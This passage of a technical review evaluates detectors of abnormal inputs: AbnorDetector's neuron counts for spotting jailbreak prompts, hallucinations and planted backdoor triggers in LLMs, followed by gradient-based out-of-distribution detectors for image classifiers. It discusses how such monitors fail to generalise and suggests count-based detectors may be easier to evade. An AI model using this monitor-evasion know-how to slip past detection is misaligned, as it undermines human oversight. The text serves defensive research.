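In a preliminary test on Llama-2 with 100 normal and 100 attack prompts, many layers had similar counts for both groups, while a few had far more active neurons for the attacks. AbnorDetector therefore uses only some layers. To choose them, it computes the share of normal prompts and the share of attack prompts that activate each neuron. It then compares each layer's two lists of shares by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists are proportional and falls as their proportions diverge. The detector keeps the layers with the lowest similarity, and in the main tests it keeps the same fraction of attention layers and MLP layers.

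This procedure depends on which neurons are active, but the classifier later receives only the number of active neurons. An invented example with two layers of four neurons shows how the neurons' identities and their number can conflict.

| Layer | Shares for normal prompts | Shares for attack prompts | Cosine similarity | Average count, normal and attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.1, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.1, 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.52 | 2.0 and 2.0 |
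| B | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.8 and 3.2 |

The procedure selects layer A, where the average count is the same for both groups, over layer B, where attacks quadruple the average. Real layers are probably less extreme, but the procedure could still discard some of the most useful counts.

The counts from the chosen layers go to a small five-layer neural network, which classifies the input as normal or abnormal. Choosing half of Llama-3.1-8B's 64 layers gives 32 counts. Zhou and colleagues train a separate classifier on labelled examples of each kind of abnormal behaviour, so the detector is supervised. They also built a version that uses the raw activations instead of counts. With a quarter of Llama-3.1-8B's layers, the classifier in that version takes 65,536 numbers as input, compared with 16 in the count version.

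### Results on jailbreak prompts

The training set for jailbreak detection had 400 normal prompts from Alpaca-GPT4, a collection of everyday instructions, and 400 attack prompts, 100 each from JailBreakV, GCG, COLD-Attack and LAA. The test used 100 new prompts from each of the five sources. The table gives the average accuracy over the five sources, with the false alarm rate on the normal prompts in brackets.

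| Model | Counts, half the layers | Counts, a quarter of the layers | Raw activations, a quarter of the layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 98.93% (1.00%) | 95.94% (0.33%) | 99.53% (1.00%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.27% (2.00%) | 90.87% (9.33%) | 99.73% (0.67%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 98.33% (2.00%) | 97.00% (2.33%) | 99.60% (0.00%) |
| Gemma-7b | 97.20% (4.33%) | 95.60% (8.00%) | 99.00% (1.67%) |

Four of the five test sets contain only attacks, so a detector that flagged every prompt would average 80%. Judging the results therefore also requires the false alarm rates, each of which comes from only 100 normal prompts.

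Zhou and colleagues compare AbnorDetector with GradSafe, which examines the gradients that a prompt produces in certain weights of Llama-2. GradSafe averaged 65.8%, although it raised a false alarm on only one normal prompt in 100. It caught 98% of the COLD-Attack prompts and 91% of the JailBreakV prompts, but 41% of those from GCG and none from LAA. Most of the gap between the two methods comes from GCG and LAA. Without these sets, GradSafe's average is 96.0%, and the average for counts from half of Llama-2's layers is 98.9%.

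AbnorDetector had a large advantage on those two sets because its classifier had trained on 100 examples of each, while GradSafe had not trained on any of the four attack types. Zhou and colleagues note that the LAA prompts share a fixed template, which the classifier can learn to recognise. The experiment shows that a detector trained on labelled examples of an attack can recognise other examples of that attack. It can't show whether counts are more informative than gradients, because the two detectors did not have the same training examples.

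### Counts and raw activations

The comparison between counts and raw activations is fairer because both used the same training prompts and the same kind of classifier. With a quarter of the layers, counts scored 2.60 to 8.87 percentage points lower than raw activations. The largest gap on a single attack set was for COLD-Attack on Llama-3.1-8B, where the classifier using counts detected 76% of the prompts and the one using raw activations detected all of them.

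Using fewer layers also hurts detection more with counts than with raw activations. With an eighth of Llama-2's layers, the average for counts fell to 84.54%, with only 65.67% on GCG, while raw activations still averaged 99.6%. A layer's raw activations show which neurons respond and how strongly, so a few layers can be enough. A count reduces each layer to one number, so the classifier needs counts from many layers.

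*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) suggests why this loss matters. It finds that jailbreaks cause subtle, structured changes in a model's internal activity rather than disrupting it as a whole. A count of active neurons could miss such changes, because it stays almost the same if some neurons in a layer become active while a similar number become inactive.

Counts don't make the detector noticeably faster either. Llama-2 took 52.86 seconds to process 1,000 prompts of 256 tokens. With half the layers, both versions of AbnorDetector added about 11.6% to this time, mostly for copying the activations out of the model. The classifier itself took 0.04 seconds with counts and 0.18 seconds with raw activations. With a quarter of the layers, the extra time was 5% to 6% for the three smaller models and about 1.3% for the 70B model, again with almost no difference between the versions.

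### False answers and backdoor triggers

Zhou and colleagues also tested AbnorDetector on hallucinations, which are fluent but false answers. They appended either a correct or a false answer to each question and had the detector classify the combined text. The training set had 1,600 texts of each kind from four datasets. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, counts of active neurons did little better than chance, while raw activations averaged 67.96% across the four models.

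Accuracy was above 85% in most tests on the other three datasets, which supply background information with each question. Zhou and colleagues think false answers are easier to detect there because they clearly conflict with this information. The high scores may therefore reflect an ability to detect contradictions within a text, which is easier than recognising a false statement without supporting material.

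To test backdoor detection, they used two methods to plant triggers in all four models, then trained the classifier on prompts with and without the triggers. Using counts from half the layers, it averaged 99.92% on Llama-2 and 99.67% on Llama-3.1-70B, but 87.67% on Llama-3.1-8B and 80.59% on Gemma. Using raw activations from a quarter of the layers gave at least 99.17% on every model and trigger. The triggers were fixed phrases, the same in training and testing, so anyone with the labelled training examples could find them with a text search. The experiment doesn't test detection of triggers that nobody has identified yet, where a detector would be more useful.

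### Prompts from unfamiliar sources

Zhou and colleagues tested whether the jailbreak classifier generalises to two jailbreak collections it had not trained on. Using counts from half the layers, it scored at least 91.5% on MASTERKEY. With the same counts, it scored 86% to 96.5% on WildJailbreak for the three smaller models, but only 71% for Llama-3.1-70B. With raw activations from a quarter of the layers, the WildJailbreak scores were 91% for Llama-2 and 100% for the other three models, including the 70B.

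These results are encouraging, but the classifier may have learned to recognise the topics and format of its normal training prompts rather than the difference between normal and attack prompts. All the normal training prompts came from Alpaca-GPT4, and all the attacks came from elsewhere. A classifier that only recognised Alpaca prompts would do well on the original test and flag most prompts in a new attack collection, but it would also flag many harmless prompts from other sources. Zhou and colleagues do not rule this out, because they give one accuracy figure for each new collection and no separate false alarm rate for harmless prompts from a new source.

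Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found strong evidence of this problem in a similar kind of detector. They trained classifiers on raw activations at the last token, using harmless prompts from Alpaca and harmful requests from another collection. The classifiers were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same two sources. A simple classifier that used only the words and short phrases in the prompts also scored mostly above 95%.

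They then had another language model rewrite harmful requests into harmless ones with the same sentence structure. For example, a request for instructions to make a bomb became one about making bread. On Llama-3.1-8B, a classifier trained with Alpaca and AdvBench (a collection of harmful requests) accepted only 20.6% of the harmless rewrites. When they paraphrased the rewrites to change the sentence structure too, it accepted 96.0%. The classifier had apparently learned how AdvBench requests are phrased.

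Their classifiers also missed many harmful requests from new sources. One trained on Alpaca and BeaverTailsEval recognised only 29.0% of HarmBench requests with Llama-3.1-8B and 13.0% with the 70B model. AbnorDetector did much better on its two new collections, possibly because jailbreak prompts usually look less like everyday instructions than plain harmful requests do.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested the same weakness on a larger scale, with 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. He trained a linear classifier on Llama-3.1-8B's last-token activations, leaving out one dataset at a time and testing on it. AUROC was 91.2% on the left-out datasets, compared with 99.6% under the usual method, in which training and test prompts come from the same datasets. Another classifier identified a prompt's dataset from the activations alone with 89.1% accuracy. The first classifier raised false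 alarms on 17.4% of office emails from Enron, but on only 0.4% of the prompts in Dolly, a collection of ordinary instructions.

Both Fomin and Zhou and colleagues tested WildJailbreak with Llama-3.1-8B. Fomin's classifier had far more training data but an accuracy of 78.6%, compared with AbnorDetector's 95.5% with counts and 100% with raw activations. The two classifiers use different layers and different samples of prompts, so the figures are not directly comparable. Fomin's classifier also had to accept emails, technical questions and several other kinds of harmless text as normal, while AbnorDetector's normal training data came only from Alpaca. Such a narrow range of normal text makes it easier to flag an unusual attack, and probably also to wrongly flag an unusual harmless prompt.

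Wang and colleagues and Fomin did not test counts, but research on coverage suggests that counts could have a similar problem. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured seven kinds of neuron coverage on five Transformer language models. Inputs that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than merely noisy inputs did, and the paper concluded that most of the extra coverage from erroneous inputs came from their novelty. Coverage describes a whole set of inputs, so this result doesn't directly predict how counts for single prompts behave, but it weakens the argument that unusual activity indicates a fault or an attack.

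A more informative test of AbnorDetector would include deliberate attempts to evade it, as well as harmless prompts that match the attacks in length, topic and format. Zhou and colleagues argue that an attacker would find it hard to get a harmful answer while keeping the model's internal activity normal, but they did not test this. A detector that uses counts might be easier to evade than one that uses raw activations, since many different patterns of activity have the same count.

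### What makes a neuron active

The neurons in the image classifiers described earlier replace negative values with zero, so a neuron is active if its output is above zero. Some language models have neurons like this in their MLP layers. Those in Nemotron-H-8B also square positive values, and *BitSparse* (2026) reports that 92.73% of their activations are exactly zero.

The output of an attention or MLP layer has no such boundary. Its numbers can be positive or negative, and a large negative value can affect later layers as much as a large positive one. The signs are also partly arbitrary. In a model like Llama, an engineer could reverse the sign of one coordinate throughout the network and adjust the neighbouring weights so that the model still produces exactly the same text. But in the four-number example, reversing the second coordinate would change −0.9 to 0.9 and raise the count from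 2 to 3.

Counts can still work as a feature, because the coordinates of a trained model are fixed and a classifier can learn which counts are typical for that model. But a higher count of positive outputs doesn't necessarily mean that more of the network is involved in processing a prompt, which is the usual interpretation. A threshold or a trained classifier also may not transfer to another model, even one that behaves identically.

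### Other measures of how many neurons respond

One way to include negative values is to measure how concentrated a layer's output is. Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, square each number in the model's final hidden state, which is the output of the last block at the last token. They then compute what share of the total comes from the largest few per cent of the coordinates:

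Top-k energy = (sum of squares of the largest k% of coordinates, ignoring sign) / (sum of squares of all coordinates).

For the four-number example with k = 25, the largest coordinate in absolute value is −0.9, so the score is 0.81/1.1725, or 69%. Doubling all four numbers doesn't change the score but raises the count at θ = 0.2 from 2 to 3. A higher score means a sparser output, with more of the total in a few coordinates.

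Jin and colleagues found that outputs became sparser as tasks became harder. When they tested Qwen2.5-7B on 500 mathematics problems at five levels of difficulty, the correlation between difficulty and sparsity had an absolute value above 0.89 for all three measures. Sparsity also rose when they added wrong options to multiple-choice questions, gave the model text that contradicted what it had learned, or lengthened the context. Extra options also make a prompt longer, so length could explain part of the effect in two of these tests.

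Jin and colleagues link sparsity to unfamiliar inputs using a small model they trained from scratch. During training, its outputs first became more concentrated, then spread out again for patterns it had mastered but stayed comparatively sparse for unfamiliar inputs. They report that the effect is noisy for individual inputs and clear only in averages over whole datasets, which limits its use for detecting individual OOD prompts. They use it to choose worked examples of suitable difficulty for a prompt.

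*At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that translates a layer's output into a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Unfamiliar inputs, including speech transcripts with errors and successful jailbreak prompts, activated extra features that are not typical of normal inputs. This apparently opposite result is compatible with the previous finding because the two concern different coordinates. An output could be concentrated in a few of the model's own coordinates and still activate many autoencoder features. There is therefore no general rule that abnormal inputs activate more or fewer neurons.

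The same idea can apply to units larger than neurons. Mixtral is a language model in which each block contains eight sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to two of them. *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (2026) measures the effective number of experts over which the router's preferences are spread. The lowest value in any layer was 6.19 for harmless prompts and 6.03 for harmful ones. Overall, the harmful prompts were not concentrated on fewer experts, so this count seems to be of little use for detection.

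*NeuroActiSep* (2026) uses information about which neurons are active, which a count discards. It ranks the neurons in the MLP layers by how well they separate prompts that lead to factual hallucinations from those that don't, and trains a classifier on a very small selected set. The classifier uses activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model writes an answer. The selected neurons remained useful on factual questions from new sources. The study did not test mathematics or programming, which might require a different set of neurons.

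## Gradients with respect to the input

For a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, the input gradient is a list of 3,072 numbers, one for each red, green or blue value. Each number measures how strongly a small change to that value would affect an output. A single backward pass, from the output back through the layers, computes all of them.

If a network's neurons replace negative values with zero, the gradient of a logit with respect to the input depends only on the weights and on which neurons are active. In the fruit network, the impossible fruit with r = 25 activates the same neurons as the apple, so its apple logit has the same gradient, (6, 3). The gradient adds no information about the input beyond the binary pattern of active neurons, but it weights each active neuron by its effect on the output.

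### Temperature scaling in ODIN

ODIN, the best-known detector of this kind, comes from Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*. It starts from the softmax confidence and changes it in two ways. The first is to divide every logit by a temperature T before applying the softmax:

S(x; T) = exp(f_ŷ(x)/T) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x)/T),

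where ŷ is the predicted class. A typical value of T is 1,000, which makes the probabilities almost equal, so only tiny differences remain for the detector to use.

Suppose a normal photograph of a dog has logits of 10 for dog, 8 for cat and 0 for lorry, and an OOD image has 10, 7.3 and 7.3. At T = 1, their confidences are 88.1% and 88.2%, so the OOD image looks slightly more normal. At T = 1,000, they are 33.47% and 33.39%, so the dog photograph looks more normal. The ordinary softmax depends mostly on the runner-up, whereas at a high temperature the score depends on the average gap between the top logit and the others, which is 6 for the dog and 2.7 for the OOD image. Liang and colleagues found that normal images generally had larger average gaps. Raising T above about 100 made little further difference.

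### The step that raises confidence

The second change uses the input gradient. ODIN computes the gradient of log S(x; T), moves every pixel value by a small fixed amount ε in the direction that raises the confidence, and runs the network again on the altered image:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log S(x; T)).

The final score is S(x̃; T), and ODIN flags the image if this is below a threshold. The step raises the confidence of every image, so it helps only if normal images gain more. For a small ε,

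log S(x̃; T) ≈ log S(x; T) + ε‖∇ₓ log S(x; T)‖₁,

where ‖·‖₁ means the sum of the absolute values. The gain is therefore proportional to the size of the gradient. On CIFAR-10, Liang and colleagues found that normal images tended to have larger gradients than OOD images with the same softmax score.

The fruit network can show the effect with T = 1 and ε = 0.1. A large apple with r = 2.5 and s = 1.5 has logits of 7.5 and 4.5, and a small bead with r = 1.6 and s = 0.2 has logits of 3 and 0. The gap is 3 for both, so they start with the same confidence.

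| | Large apple | Small bead |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence before the step | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| Gradient of the gap between the logits | (3, −3) | (2, −1) |
| Input after the step | r = 2.6, s = 1.4 | r = 1.7, s = 0.1 |
| Gap after the step | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Confidence after the step | 97.3% | 96.4% |

The apple gains more because it activates the second neuron as well as the first, which makes the gap more sensitive to both measurements. This difference is not guaranteed. The original apple and bead, with r = 3 and r = 2.5, have the same gap of 5 and the same gradient of the gap, (2, −1), so ODIN gives them identical scores at any temperature. The third neuron distinguishes them, but it adds the same amount to both logits, so it doesn't change the gap.

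### The 2017 results and their tuning

Liang and colleagues reported large improvements over plain softmax confidence. The table gives some of their results for a DenseNet, a convolutional network in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block. TinyImageNet contains photographs in 200 classes.

| Normal data | OOD data | FPR95, softmax | FPR95, ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|
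| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet, cropped | 34.7% | 4.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 57.1% | 47.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet, shrunk | 82.2% | 44.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Random noise | 88.3% | 0.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 81.8% | 81.4% |

ODIN worked best on noise and cropped images. It hardly helped a CIFAR-100 network detect CIFAR-10 images, which have the same size and style but different classes.

These results also depended on OOD examples. For each OOD dataset, Liang and colleagues used 1,000 images to choose the combination of ten temperatures and 21 step sizes with the lowest FPR95, then tested on the remaining images. They argued that the choice of tuning data hardly matters, and most tuning sets did give the same results on the CIFAR-10 DenseNet. However, tuning on cropped images from the LSUN scene dataset raised FPR95 on shrunk TinyImageNet images from 7.5% to 14.9%, still far below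 the 40.7% for plain softmax.

For cropped LSUN scenes, the best size for the gradient step was zero on all three CIFAR-10 networks, so temperature scaling alone lowered the DenseNet's FPR95 from 39.3% to 8.7%. Salehi and colleagues say that temperature scaling generally improves separation more than the input step does.

### ODIN without OOD examples

*Generalized ODIN* (Hsu, Shen and colleagues, 2020) removed the need for OOD tuning data by fixing T at 1,000 and choosing the step size that most increased the average score of normal validation images. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, FPR95 was 48.1% on shrunk TinyImageNet images (7.6% for a tuned version) and 51.3% on photos of house numbers (13.8% for the tuned version).

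Tuning may not explain the whole difference, because Hsu and colleagues copied the tuned figures from an earlier paper, which used a separately trained DenseNet. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, the untuned version did better on two of the three datasets in their comparison.

Whether untuned ODIN improves on plain softmax depends on the network and the measure. On CIFAR-100 it was clearly better. On CIFAR-10 its AUROC was worse than softmax's on five of six photographic datasets, but its FPR95 was better on five of the six.

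Hsu and colleagues also separated new classes from new styles. They trained a network on photographs of 173 kinds of object, then tested it on photographs of other objects and on drawings.

| Test images | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, untuned ODIN |
|---|---|---|
| New classes, photographs | 75.1% | 69.9% |
| Known classes, sketches | 75.5% | 80.7% |
| Known classes, quick doodles | 78.8% | 96.4% |
| New classes, quick doodles | 80.5% | 96.9% |

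ODIN was much better than softmax at detecting doodles but worse with new classes in the same style, which are what most researchers mean by OOD. The early benchmarks mixed the two kinds of change because their OOD images came from other datasets and had often been cropped or shrunk.

### A step that lowers confidence

In *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2025) ran ODIN on OpenOOD, a platform for comparing detectors on the same networks and datasets. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, ODIN had a worse FPR95 than plain softmax on all six OOD datasets. On CIFAR-100, for example, FPR95 was 77.00% for ODIN and 53.08% for softmax.

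They attribute the worse result to the input step. Normal images already have high confidence, so the step can't raise it much, but it can give falsely high confidence to images from similar but unknown classes. The temperature may also be partly responsible. The energy score, which has no input step but also depends on the size of the logits, had a worse FPR95 than softmax on all six datasets too.

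Their own detector, PRO, instead changes the image in several small steps that lower the confidence, and keeps the lowest score along the way. It assumes that OOD images lose confidence more easily. For CIFAR-100 images, this reduced the FPR95 of softmax confidence from 53.08% to 38.22%, although AUROC rose only from 87.19% to 88.18%. On handwritten digits, it made both measures worse. PRO performed better on a network trained to resist small perturbations, where its best version had an FPR95 of 29.56% on CIFAR-100 images.

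ODIN relies on the scores of normal images being more sensitive to small input changes than those of abnormal images, and PRO relies on them being less sensitive. Both can be true because Liang and colleagues compared images with equal confidence, while Chen and colleagues compared averages over all images. The network is usually more confident on normal images, and the ordinary softmax is nearly flat at high confidence, so the scores of normal images can change less on average even if they would change more at equal confidence.

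### Zero gradients in attribution maps

An attribution map highlights the parts of an image that most influenced a classifier's answer. Many such maps use gradients with respect to the activations in a convolutional layer, where each position still corresponds to a region of the image. *GAIA* (2023) presents a detector, also called GAIA, that checks these gradients for irregularities. It is based on the premise that an attribution map can't sensibly explain the classifier's answer for a kind of object that wasn't in the training data.

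One version, GAIA-Z, relies on the observation that OOD images produce far fewer gradients that are exactly zero. For each channel, it computes

z = (number of positions where ∂S_c/∂A ≠ 0) / (number of positions),

where S_c is the logit of the predicted class and A is the activation at a position. The score is the square root of the sum of z² over all channels and layers, and a higher score is more abnormal.

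Suppose a layer has two channels with four positions each. A normal image has gradients of 0, 0.3, 0, 0 in one channel and 0.2, 0, −0.1, 0 in the other. The shares of non-zero gradients are 0.25 and 0.5, so the score is √(0.0625 + 0.25) = 0.56. An OOD image with three non-zero gradients in one channel and four in the other scores √(0.5625 + 1) = 1.25.

GAIA-Z is therefore a count, like the number of active neurons, but of gradients instead of activations. Multiplying every gradient by 1,000 would not change it. The two counts are related because an inactive neuron passes no gradient back. A position has a zero gradient if every path from it to the output goes through an inactive neuron, so more active neurons in later layers generally mean fewer zero gradients.

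*GAIA* includes a proof that a feature whose gradient is always zero gets no importance in an attribution map. This explains why fewer zeros produce a messier map, but not why OOD images should have fewer zeros, a claim that rests on empirical evidence.

### Channel averages

The other version, GAIA-A, builds on Grad-CAM, a common attribution method that weights each channel by its average gradient. OOD images tend to produce more extreme averages. For each channel, GAIA-A computes

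a = |average inner gradient| / √|average output gradient|.

The inner gradient is the derivative of the network's last feature map with respect to the channel's activations. The output gradient is the derivative of the sum of all classes' log softmax probabilities with respect to that feature map. For example, if the averages are 0.1 and 0.04, then a = 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. GAIA-A combines the channels the same way as GAIA-Z.

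The division matters because the inner and output gradients differ in opposite directions between normal and OOD images. On ImageNet, FPR95 was 56.72% with the inner gradient alone, 67.02% with the output gradient alone and 37.42% with both.

### GAIA's results

The table gives FPR95 averaged over the OOD datasets in each test (five for CIFAR and four for ImageNet), with AUROC in brackets. None of the detectors could use extra OOD data for tuning.

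| Normal data and network | Softmax | ODIN | GAIA-Z | GAIA-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet34 | 50.58% (89.48%) | 41.09% (92.63%) | 3.26% (99.28%) | 12.73% (97.53%) |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet40 | 46.26% (89.04%) | 37.09% (91.81%) | 17.96% (96.72%) | 18.78% (96.55%) |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet34 | 82.84% (74.26%) | 82.61% (72.67%) | 29.10% (94.93%) | 68.97% (86.42%) |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet40 | 81.26% (77.09%) | 80.10% (78.36%) | 38.63% (90.30%) | 36.29% (93.37%) |
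| ImageNet, BiT-S | 76.96% (79.29%) | 72.99% (82.56%) | 52.92% (86.89%) | 37.42% (91.90%) |

Both versions of GAIA beat softmax and ODIN on average, but GAIA-Z was inconsistent. With CIFAR-100 and the WideResNet, its FPR95 was 15.19% on house numbers but 87.06% on TinyImageNet, where softmax had 76.94%. On ImageNet, it did well on textures, with an FPR95 of 11.32%, but slightly worse than softmax on photographs of plants and animals. GAIA-A was more consistent, though ASH, the detector that prunes and rescales activations, had a better average FPR95 on ImageNet, at 32.18%.

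Users have to choose which layers the detector uses, although *GAIA* describes it as free of hyperparameters. The ImageNet figures come from the last block only. Using all four blocks would raise FPR95 to 63.28% for GAIA-Z and 42.38% for GAIA-A.

### Vanishing gradients, noise and cost

A common objection to gradient detectors is that gradients can vanish when a network is confident. *Know Your Limits* (2020) proves that the derivative of a softmax probability with respect to any logit approaches zero as a logit grows without limit. In the fruit network at T = 1, the total size of the gradient of the log confidence is about 0.02 for the original apple but less than 10⁻²¹ for the impossible fruit, even though the impossible fruit is extremely abnormal.

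The objection applies mainly to gradients that pass through an ordinary softmax. At T = 1,000, the gradients of the apple and the impossible fruit differ by only about 2%, because the probabilities are no longer close to 0 and 1. GAIA-Z avoids the problem by using the logit. GAIA-A uses a softmax, but sums the log probabilities of all C classes. The derivative of the sum with respect to logit j is 1 − C·pⱼ, where pⱼ is the probability of class j. With ten classes and near-total confidence, the derivative is about −9 for the predicted class and 1 for each of the others, so it does not vanish.

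Gradients are also noisy, because a small change to the input can switch a neuron on or off and make the gradient jump. Gu, Qiao and Li (2025) use this noise as a signal in *Gradient Short-Circuit*. They observe that gradient directions are fairly consistent around a normal input but disorganised or conflicting around an OOD input. A detector that uses a single gradient can't measure this difference.

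Gradient-based detectors need a modest amount of extra computation. ODIN needs a forward pass, a backward pass and a second forward pass, and PRO needs several rounds of passes. Gu and colleagues avoid the second forward pass in their own detector by estimating the new outputs from the gradient. GAIA can process many images at once because each image has its own activation gradients. According to *GAIA*, detectors that use weight gradients, such as GradNorm, must process images one at a time.

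A more basic objection is that the gradients may be redundant. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) cites an argument by Igoe and colleagues that most of the information in a classifier's gradients can be recovered from its layer outputs. In the fruit network, the pattern of active neurons fully determines each logit's gradient. A gradient can still be a useful summary because it picks out the activity that affects the answer.

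### Pretrained networks and Vision Transformers

How a network was trained also affects how well these detectors work. In *GradPCA*, Seleznova, Chou and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of networks with similar designs and similar accuracy on normal images. One network in each pair was pretrained on a large general dataset, and the other was trained only on the task. ODIN and GAIA came closer to the best detectors on the networks without pretraining. Seleznova and colleagues suggest that general-purpose features suppress the irregularities that such detectors rely on. This is a practical drawback because engineers often start from a pretrained network.

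GAIA also performs worse on Vision Transformers. *GAIA* attributes this to the way these networks encode positions, which makes attribution difficult. GAIA-Z also has a simpler problem, because Vision Transformers normally use smooth activation functions. The derivatives of these functions are almost never exactly zero, so nearly every position would count as non-zero for both normal and OOD images. Gradients can still be useful in these networks, since NAC-UE relies partly on them and did well with a Vision Transformer.

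## Gradients with respect to the weights

A weight gradient measures how the loss on an input would change if the network's weights changed slightly. During training, the loss compares the network's output with the correct label. A detector doesn't have access to the correct label, so its designer has to choose another target, and this choice largely determines what the gradient measures.

Two detectors of this kind are based on opposite predictions. Lee and AlRegib (2020), in *Gradients as a Measure of Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, expect larger gradients for unfamiliar inputs, because the network would have to change more to represent them. Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, expect larger gradients for normal inputs, so their detector, GradNorm, flags inputs with small gradients. Both predictions can be right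 because the detectors use different targets.

### Confounding labels

An ordinary label marks one class as correct. Lee and AlRegib use a "confounding label", which marks several classes or none. In their experiments, it marks every class.

They illustrate the idea with a network trained to recognize dogs and horses that must now learn a new label. For a picture of a dog, the network already has suitable features and only needs to connect them to the new label. For an unfamiliar picture, it would also have to learn new features, so the gradient should be larger.

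The loss is binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. If the label answers yes for all C classes, the loss is

L = −(1/C) Σₖ log σ(fₖ),

where fₖ is the logit of class k and σ(f) = 1/(1 + e^(−f)). For each set of weights in the network, the detector adds up the squares of the gradients. The result is a list with one number per set, which a small second network classifies as familiar or unfamiliar.

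In the final layer of the fruit network, the sum of squares is 0.002 for the original apple and 1.56 for the glass bead. The apple's logits of 9 and 4 already give a fairly confident yes for both classes. The bead's melon logit is 0, so the weights would have to change more to produce a yes. This matches Lee and AlRegib's prediction.

The table gives AUROC for their CIFAR-10 network. The Mahalanobis column is for the version that perturbs the input and combines several layers.

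| OOD data | Softmax | ODIN | Mahalanobis | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 88.30% | 94.93% | 97.10% | 99.84% |
| TinyImageNet | 90.06% | 91.86% | 99.68% | 93.18% |
| LSUN scenes | 92.79% | 94.48% | 99.86% | 99.86% |

The gradient detector had an important advantage because its second network trained on gradients from the same OOD dataset it was tested on. Huang and colleagues reran the method on ImageNet with random noise as the only OOD training data. Its average AUROC was 78.27%, slightly below the 79.29% for plain softmax confidence, but its FPR95 was better (70.15% against 76.96%).

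Lee, Lehman and colleagues (2023) extended the method to adversarial images in *Probing the Purview of Neural Networks via Gradient Analysis*. In a more demanding test, they trained the detector on one attack, the basic iterative method, and tested it on six others. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet, the detector generalised well to five of the six, with AUROC between 90.11% and 97.71%, but poorly to the semantic attack, with AUROC of 60.50%.

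The method was less successful with OOD images that resemble the normal data. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, its AUROC on the ResNet was 85.78%, compared with 87.71% for softmax confidence, even though its training data included CIFAR-100 images. Lee and colleagues also found that the gap between normal and OOD gradients was wider for a network trained on handwritten digits than for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They attribute this to the richer features that a network learns from varied data.

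The confounding label may not be essential. One experiment replaced it with a label that marks only the predicted class. AUROC hardly changed for house numbers (from 99.90% to 99.84%) and fell from 96.88% to 95.09% for ImageNet pictures. It fell further for some attacks, including from 96.19% to 88.82% for the basic iterative method.

### The uniform target in GradNorm

GradNorm uses a target that gives every class the same probability, 1/C. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

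KL = Σₖ (1/C) · log((1/C)/pₖ),

where pₖ is the network's probability for class k. The divergence is zero when all the probabilities are equal and grows as the network becomes more confident. Normal inputs usually get more confident predictions, so Huang and colleagues expect them to have a larger divergence and a larger gradient.

The score uses only the gradient with respect to the final layer's weights. Let hᵢ be the activation of neuron i in the penultimate layer and wᵢₖ the weight between that neuron and class k. The probabilities come from a softmax with temperature T.

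1. The derivative of the divergence with respect to the logit of class k is (pₖ − 1/C)/T.
2. Increasing wᵢₖ by a small amount raises that logit by hᵢ times the amount, so the derivative with respect to the weight is hᵢ(pₖ − 1/C)/T.
3. GradNorm adds up the absolute values of these derivatives (their L1 norm). Each is a product of a term for the neuron and a term for the class, so the sum factorises:

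S = (1/T) · (Σᵢ |hᵢ|) · (Σₖ |pₖ − 1/C|).

The first sum is the L1 norm of the penultimate activations, and the second is the total distance of the class probabilities from uniform. For example, suppose that T = 1 and an input produces activations of (2, 0, 1, 1) and probabilities of (0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05). The differences from 1/4 are 0.6, −0.2, −0.2 and −0.2, which gives this gradient:

| Activation | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 | Sum of absolute values |
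|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 2.4 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.6 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 0.6 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 1.2 |

The total is 4.8, which matches the formula, since the activations add up to 4, the distances from 1/4 add up to 1.2, and 4 × 1.2 = 4.8. A second input has activations of (1, 0, 0.5, 0.5) and probabilities of (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2). Its activations add up to 2 and its distances to 0.3, so its score is 0.6. Under GradNorm it would count as much more abnormal than the first input.

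### How the target changes the direction

In the fruit network, GradNorm is 5.9 for the apple and 4.9 for the bead. The probabilities are the same for both, so the difference comes entirely from the activations, which sum to 6 for the apple and 5 for the bead. With the confounding label, the bead had the larger gradient. Both predictions are therefore correct for this pair of inputs.

The direction can also reverse in the four-class example. If the target is the predicted class instead of the uniform distribution, the L1 norm of the final layer's gradient is

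2 · (Σᵢ |hᵢ|) · (1 − p),

where p is the probability of the predicted class. This gives 1.2 for the confident input and 2.4 for the uncertain one. Huang and colleagues tested this target on ImageNet and found smaller gradients for normal images, but with much more overlap between normal and OOD images. On photographs of scenes from the SUN dataset, FPR95 was about 95%, compared with 46.48% for the uniform target.

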